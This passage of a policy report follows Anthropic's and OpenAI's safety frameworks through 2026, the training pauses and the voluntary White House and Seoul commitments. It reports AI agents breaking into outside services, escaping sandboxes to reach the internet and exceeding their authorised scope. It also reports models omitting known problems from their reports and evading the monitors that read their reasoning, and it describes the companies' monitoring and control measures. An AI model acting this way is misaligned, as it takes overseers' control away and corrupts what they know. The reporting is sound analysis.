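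### The breaches Anthropic reported

When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter in the first year:

- It finished a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do first.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
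- In one field, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. A company that admits to being three days late probably takes its rules seriously. The missing techniques are more worrying than the delay, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can fail to detect that the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic responded mostly by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, though it also began tracking the missing techniques systematically. Its reasons were plausible. Teams had been rushing their tests to meet the three-month deadline, and nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. But the strength of the promise to pause depended on the tests that triggered it, and Anthropic could redesign those tests after finding them hard to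 carry out.

### Obligations that changed before they applied

Version 2.0 also removed a trigger for ASL-3 precautions. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to self-replication would have required them. From October 2024, the equivalent result was only a "checkpoint", which called for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at that level were dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

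The same revision gave management an alternative to stopping. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. These measures had to provide "the same level of assurance" but could be simpler or faster to implement, such as blocking some of the model's answers. The two officials had to share their plan with the board and the trust, but needed neither's consent. If interim measures failed, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any equally or more capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard. The duty to pause therefore survived, although Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights.

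Anthropic made two changes in 2025, much closer to the time when the obligations would apply. In its original announcement, it had promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It then activated its first ASL-3 safeguards in May without having written the ASL-4 measures. Anthropic replied that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and said it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In March it had also added more demanding thresholds for weapons and AI research, but it had not described the safeguards those thresholds would require. Without that description, nobody could say how long a pause would have to last.

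On 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into force, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Version 2.0 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded every "sophisticated" insider. The term covered anyone, regardless of skill, who had continuing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard now required Anthropic to protect the weights only against insiders who had no such access and could not request it.

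Anthropic described this as a minor revision. It argued that the biological weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights.

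The argument has some merit, but a single employee who stole the weights could publish them for anyone to use. Anthropic had warned in its 2023 policy that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training it. Critics also object that Anthropic changed the standard just as it first had to meet it. The company may have been able to meet the old wording too, but its explanation of the change did not address whether it could.

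### How version 3.0 replaced the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not yet reached one of its AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had for some models, and a written case that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own, so it would not by itself have forced a pause. The next research threshold required much stronger security, at least enough to stop theft by states.

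Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, the company recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong case that even state-backed thieves could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such AI is to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. The company no longer promises to follow its own recommendation, although it might still do so.

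| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards are not ready | "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay release | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations |
| If rivals are less careful | Their risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Safeguards for future models | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | A specific list of controls "is overly rigid" |
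| Preparing for what comes next | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defines this as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

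A model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would not trigger either promise. Anthropic still promises to maintain safeguards against people with basic technical training who want to make such weapons, and to keep them at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, whatever its rivals do.

### Roadmaps, reports and reviewers

Version 3.0 also added publishing requirements. The public goals in the table belong to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the safety work Anthropic hopes to finish and on which it later grades itself. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By 2 April 2026 it had met two goals, by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects. These will be a better test, because starting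 a project is much easier than making it work.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, covering the risks that remain after Anthropic's precautions and explaining whether the benefits justify those risks. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if rivals' models are equally risky. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the analysis is good enough.

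Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see almost everything, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticisms, including of how the company treated them. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report and can act before receiving them. In February none of its models was capable enough to require a review, although Anthropic was running trials.

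These duties are more thorough than any in the earlier versions, and they make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing. They give the company a reason to avoid decisions it would be embarrassed to explain, but they don't oblige it to stop if it explains that stopping would cost too much.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, words this as "we would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic did pause some training later that summer, but a company can keep a promise to consider pausing without actually pausing.

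Anthropic also changed its threshold for a highly capable model. By version 3.4, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in pace, or was expected to, for reasons that plausibly included automated research. If a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress but automated research kept it at its old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI would be responsible for half the progress. It reasons that the two effects could continue to cancel each other out, whereas the threshold is meant to identify progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold has been hard to define.

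Version 3.4 also narrowed Anthropic's promise to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. The company now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with as little removed as possible. It gave its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. Sharing the complete reports with fewer people could make leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

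### One model under each version

Suppose Anthropic trains a model called Heron, and tests show that it could double the pace of AI progress. The company can protect Heron's weights from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service, and it needs eight months to fix this. A rival that has disclosed little about its own precautions is three months behind.

| Version | What Anthropic must do | Effect of the rival |
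|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Stop training, define ASL-4 and install its security measures before resuming | None |
| 2.2 (2025) | Hold Heron back until it has at least ASL-4 security | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Publish an analysis of the risk | Removes the duty to delay |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Publish an analysis of the risk and "strongly consider" a pause | Removes the duty to delay |

Version 2.2 leaves some room for argument, because its detailed procedure for interim measures and pauses was written for ASL-3. Management might have claimed that similar interim measures could replace ASL-4 security, but it would have struggled to show that they gave the same assurance against a foreign intelligence service.

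Under version 3.0, what Anthropic must do depends on the rival. If the rival was two years behind, Anthropic would have to delay Heron. If the rival unexpectedly caught up after six months, Anthropic could go ahead even though its security was still two months from ready. If the rival was three months behind and could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic would have to match its precautions. Because this rival has disclosed little, Anthropic has no strong evidence about its precautions and so no duty to wait. Anthropic therefore faces a higher standard when its competitor is careful than when its competitor is careless or secretive. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning, but it makes the promise weakest when the industry as a whole is most dangerous.

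### Whether pausing alone does any good

If Anthropic paused Heron for the full eight months, the rival would catch up after three and lead for the other five. The public would gain three months without such a model and might then face one from a less careful company. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues more generally that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the companies that had stopped would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

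Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found the evidence too ambiguous to persuade anyone. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, it might need some protections that no company could achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

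Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It deserves some credit for removing the promise openly, since a quiet dilution would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

The argument about rivals is weaker for Heron because the unsolved problem is theft. If a foreign state steals the weights, a less careful group will have a model that it might otherwise have taken years to build. Training Heron without adequate security could therefore cause the outcome that Anthropic wants to avoid by not pausing. The argument is stronger when the missing safeguard is a filter on what customers can ask, because a rival's customers could soon ask the same things.

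It also assumes that the rival would ignore the pause. A company that gave up eight months of revenue would give governments much stronger evidence of danger than a paragraph in a Risk Report. Governments might still do nothing, and the company would have lost the revenue anyway. But if every developer reasons that its own restraint is pointless, none will stop, even if all would prefer that they all did. The original promise was an attempt to break that deadlock by having one company go first.

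Critics say that a promise dropped when it becomes burdensome was never a constraint. Much of the history supports them. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it wrote the policy so that their behaviour would not excuse it from pausing. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an emergency on the scale of a rogue state threatening the world, yet it did so in response to ordinary competition and a change in politics. Version 3.0 acknowledges that the situation Anthropic worries about, in which a careful developer stops and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore removed the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it when doing so required a major sacrifice.

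The promise probably did change what Anthropic did while the burden of keeping it was manageable. By the company's account, the policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons and to switch on ASL-3 safeguards even though it was unsure that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic described the burden of this work as reasonable. But people had valued the promise because it committed the company to stop even when stopping would be a much heavier burden.

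The change may also affect what other developers promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. A competitor that wants to loosen its own framework can now cite Anthropic, which was the first to adopt one.

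### The part played by the board and the trust

Under the 2023 rules, which version 3.0 repeats, the board approves changes to the policy and the trustees advise. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 mentions neither body. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported removing the promise, opposed it or asked for something in return.

The trust was slow to fill board seats, so the directors it had appointed were not yet a majority when the board had to approve the change. This may have mattered, because a majority could have refused, although nothing suggests that those directors wanted to.

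The rewrite gave the trustees some direct authority. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. In the Heron example, the trustees could refuse approval themselves instead of working through the directors they elect. Version 3.2, from April 2026, also lets them demand an outside review of any Risk Report and requires Anthropic to get their approval for its choice of reviewers.

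The timing of Risk Reports could weaken this veto. They come out only every few months, and Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports, then account for the decision in the next one. The trustees might receive the report on Heron after Anthropic's researchers had been relying on the model for weeks. The board could also remove the veto without the trustees' consent, because it only has to consult them before amending the policy that contains it.

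## OpenAI's own safety promises and the training pauses of 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It created a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years. The pledge should have been among the easiest safety promises to check, because it required only arithmetic, while most depend on somebody's judgement of how dangerous a model is.

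Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

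Nobody outside the company could confirm this, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured, how much the team used, or how it would spread the 20% over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it owed the team 20, which might mean five a year, or one a year for three years and 17 in the last. On the second schedule, a shortage of chips in the first year would not have been a breach. The words "to date" also fixed the total at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI later used 1,000 units a year, it could keep its promise by giving this research five of them, or 0.5%.

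The four years run until July 2027, so in theory OpenAI could still deliver, but the team that was to use the computing power no longer exists. Nobody had a right to demand the computing power, and even the two people who ran the team could only complain or resign.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's broader promises are in its safety framework, first published in December 2023. In 2026 the company applied the thresholds in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This version covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three categories.

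| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
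| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High for weapons or cyberattacks, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. OpenAI must also have security controls that protect the model from theft during development. Before employees widely use a model rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI needs further safeguards against the model acting on its own. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the security controls.

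A Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, even if the company never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so for all three categories it adopted a stricter rule that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

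The rule to halt is firm, but OpenAI decides when a halt ends. The company writes the specification, and nobody outside has to approve it. A halt could last two years if the safeguards proved hard to design, or a few days if OpenAI decided its existing measures were good enough.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decisions under the framework, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint for one-year terms, reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without the group. The board can reverse these decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee, which has gained stronger powers since the restructuring, can review them. Employees can report suspected breaches internally and ask for a summary of the test results.

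OpenAI can also change what the framework covers. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, because it no longer thought this met its definition of severe harm. It added self-improvement as a separate category in the same revision. There are reasonable arguments for both decisions, but the first shows that OpenAI can remove a danger from the framework without making any model safer.

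### What happens if a rival is careless

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. For example, if a rival sold a model that could attack well-protected networks and did nothing to prevent misuse, OpenAI could relax its own cyber safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

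OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 exception for a competitor that is close behind, because it applies only once the competitor has the dangerous system. But OpenAI could easily be stricter than a company with no safeguards, and it would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from comparable models that other companies have released. If dangerous help is already easy to get elsewhere, the group may find that OpenAI's model adds little risk. OpenAI could therefore release a less protected model than it otherwise would, without formally lowering its requirements.

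OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

### The pauses in order

Reinforcement learning, the main kind of training that both companies paused in 2026, teaches a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. It can also teach a model to cheat, or to ignore restrictions that keep it from getting the reward.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
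|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Freezes changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month |
| July | OpenAI | Restricts the use of its best models in research after agents break into Hugging Face, and later pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| July and August | Anthropic | Pauses cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning after its own models gain access to outside systems |
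| 7 August | OpenAI | Announces that Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity and pauses some work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Makes its two-week pause public and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Begins to release Astra, with limits on its cyber abilities |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Stops training its most capable models after one gains limited internet access |
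| 28 September | OpenAI | The press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |

### Why OpenAI paused in the summer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not name the other four. In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

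The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described it on 18 August, when the two weeks appear to have been over. If so, the pause began by about 4 August, before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI later confirmed that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to strengthen its training systems.

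The framework did not clearly require a pause. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than High in cybersecurity, and a High rating doesn't oblige it to stop training. If it finds evidence that safeguards are failing, it must check the evidence and review the safeguards. OpenAI went further by pausing training, and the break-in is the most convincing explanation.

Outside pressure may have influenced the announcement more than the pause itself. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had also left recently, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. These stories gave OpenAI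 a good reason to publicise a pause, but the Financial Times report can't explain the decision to pause, which came about two weeks earlier.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of stopping for a fixed period. That is a better test than the length of a pause, but it is harder for outsiders to apply because OpenAI sets the standards and decides when it has met them.

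OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. The company previously monitored only some of its training and research use. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that monitoring, which will continue after the pause in training, adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. This is separate from the 20% it pledged to safety research in 2023.

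### Whether Astra should have triggered a halt

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Other work on Astra could continue.

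The framework best explains this step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI acted within a day of a test result that outsiders had not seen. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, so the company could not wait until it was certain.

But OpenAI may have broken its promise to halt development until it specified safeguards for Critical models. It had published no such specification, yet it continued some of the work. That looks like a breach if a forecast is enough to trigger the promise.

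OpenAI has two possible answers. The first is that the framework's general rule on forecasts requires additional safeguards, while the instruction to halt is listed under the Critical threshold itself, which OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra met. The second is that the measures it announced on 7 August, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, were the missing specification. The framework's wording supports the first answer better. If OpenAI could write a Critical standard overnight, the rule to halt would have very little force.

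OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026). It therefore never acknowledged having a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the rule was written for.

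OpenAI had not finished updating the framework either. It had expected to do so before reaching this point, but had not promised to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later OpenAI assessed Astra against the thresholds from 2025 and cited no new version. With the update, outsiders would have known what a Critical model needed before OpenAI decided that Astra had it.

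### The restart and the restricted release

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. It had held the run back while it set higher safety and security standards for the training environment. The framework gave it a reason to wait, because a successor to a model that was probably Critical would probably be Critical too. The Hugging Face incident gave it another by exposing weaknesses in the environments where it trained and tested models.

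OpenAI restarted the run four days before it rated Astra Critical. If it had given the rating first, it would have had to explain how training could resume under the rule for Critical models. The order may reflect how long the tests took, and OpenAI said it had put the new requirements in place before restarting. But it published no outside assessment showing that the run met them.

The limits on Astra's release are easier to connect to the framework, which requires safeguards before OpenAI can sell a High or Critical model. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more people access for defensive work later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

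These limits had a commercial cost, since customers generally pay for a model to finish the job. They also addressed a weakness. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's refusals, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI relied on other systems to catch those.

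OpenAI also tested whether a model struggling with a hard task would attack the systems around it. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result supports OpenAI's decision to release Astra, but OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, and Astra could still behave badly in other situations.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had a weaker written duty to stop, because in February it had replaced its promise to pause. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during external evaluations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests.

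Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a tool to catch models that try to escape or probe their surroundings. The company told Axios that it had wanted time to add this monitoring and strengthen the isolation around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

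Anthropic did not cite its policy's promise to "strongly consider" a pause as the reason it stopped training. As at OpenAI, the incidents explain the decision better than the promise does. Anthropic paused after giving up its broader promise, which is some evidence that developers will stop training when they have lost control of a model's actions, whatever their policies require. A pause to repair a company's own systems is easier to justify to investors than one that protects only the public, because an unreliable model also threatens the business.

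The April freeze is stronger evidence of caution, since it came before the incidents. Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some training runs accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thoughts. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, during which it found problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use and removed those tasks until they were fixed.

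Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic dates the effort to early April and says most teams had met their targets by early summer, although Axios' account could give the impression that the moves followed the summer's incidents. The company had decided that its models had become attractive to well-equipped attackers and its defences were not keeping up. Giving up most new features for several months was a sacrifice, but customers and competitors could not tell how much revenue Anthropic lost.

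None of this work prevented the incidents, because Anthropic had paid too little attention to evaluations run by other organisations. In a later account, Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on all the latest models it planned to release, while Anthropic paused only the tasks it considered riskier. OpenAI told the public on 18 August, when its largest run was still paused. Anthropic told the public on 31 August, after most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, so anyone who thought this was too early had little chance to object.

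### The September stop

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. After the pause became public later that month, the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, but OpenAI has since attributed it to the 20 September incident.

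The 2025 framework did not require OpenAI to stop so much work because of one failure. The monitoring rules it had adopted in August only required staff to pause the activity that caused the alert. OpenAI presumably stopped the rest because other training might have had the same weakness. It also had strong political reasons to be careful, because a Senate investigation into the July break-in was already open. Even so, the timing suggests that the escape was the immediate cause.

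During the 11-day stop, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out that an agent could find a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI also barred live internet access during frontier training, which helps protect against flaws it did not find as well as those it did.

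Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

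### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back a release as well as pausing training. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed on 18 November that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

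This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up something it had planned. The framework, the incidents and outside pressure all help explain the decision. If the model was Critical, as its predecessor was, the framework required OpenAI to show that the model would not cause severe harm by acting on its own. That is hard to show for a model that exceeds its authority, though OpenAI could have relied on other safeguards, such as monitoring. The July break-in and the September escape had made this failure much harder to excuse. Releasing the model during that month's arguments about AI safety would also have been embarrassing.

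The commercial loss was probably modest, because customers missed an upgrade but could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. The company has not published the test results or said who made the decision. In its November post, it said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such judgements and that the board's committee may oversee them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework compelled the chief executive to hold the model back or he would have done so anyway.

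### What had resumed by December

By December OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, including with reinforcement learning. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and its later announcements about resuming training do not mention them separately. Anthropic was running cyber evaluations again by 31 August, internally and with outside partners. Some of its riskiest reinforcement learning was still on hold until it had a manual review or an improved monitoring tool, and the company gave no date for resuming that work.

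OpenAI had also made some of its emergency measures permanent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. It could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

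OpenAI had still not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reviewed the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known problems when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI published no comparison with GPT-6.1, so the effect of the delay is unclear, but the extra time did not produce a model that was plainly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

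OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in self-improvement. If a model reaches the next self-improvement threshold, the 2025 framework again requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified the safeguards.

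## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, and who kept them

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Joint promises ease competitive pressure only if each signatory can tell whether the others are keeping theirs. Neither set included a penalty for breaking the promises or appointed anyone to check compliance.

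### The promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. Two broader promises were to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

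The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market, so a signatory had no obligations for a new model that fell short of GPT-4. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for companies well behind the leaders.

The commitments had no deadlines. Companies undertook them "immediately" and said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on its way. President Trump later rescinded that order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

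### The promises at Seoul

The sixteen companies at Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it couldn't do so.

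The Seoul wording is stricter than anything in the White House commitments, but each company sets its own limit. One signatory could decide that a model is intolerable if it gives any help with a biological weapon, and another only if it can design a new disease unaided. Both would have kept the promise to set a threshold, but the second would probably never have to stop.

The promise to be open about these commitments also has an exception. Companies need not publish details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*), but they should still give those details to trusted bodies, including their own governments. The company decides what is disproportionate, and the public cannot know whether the details reached anyone.

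Four developers had already made a similar promise at the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not given the institute that access by late April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit.

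### Scoring sixteen companies

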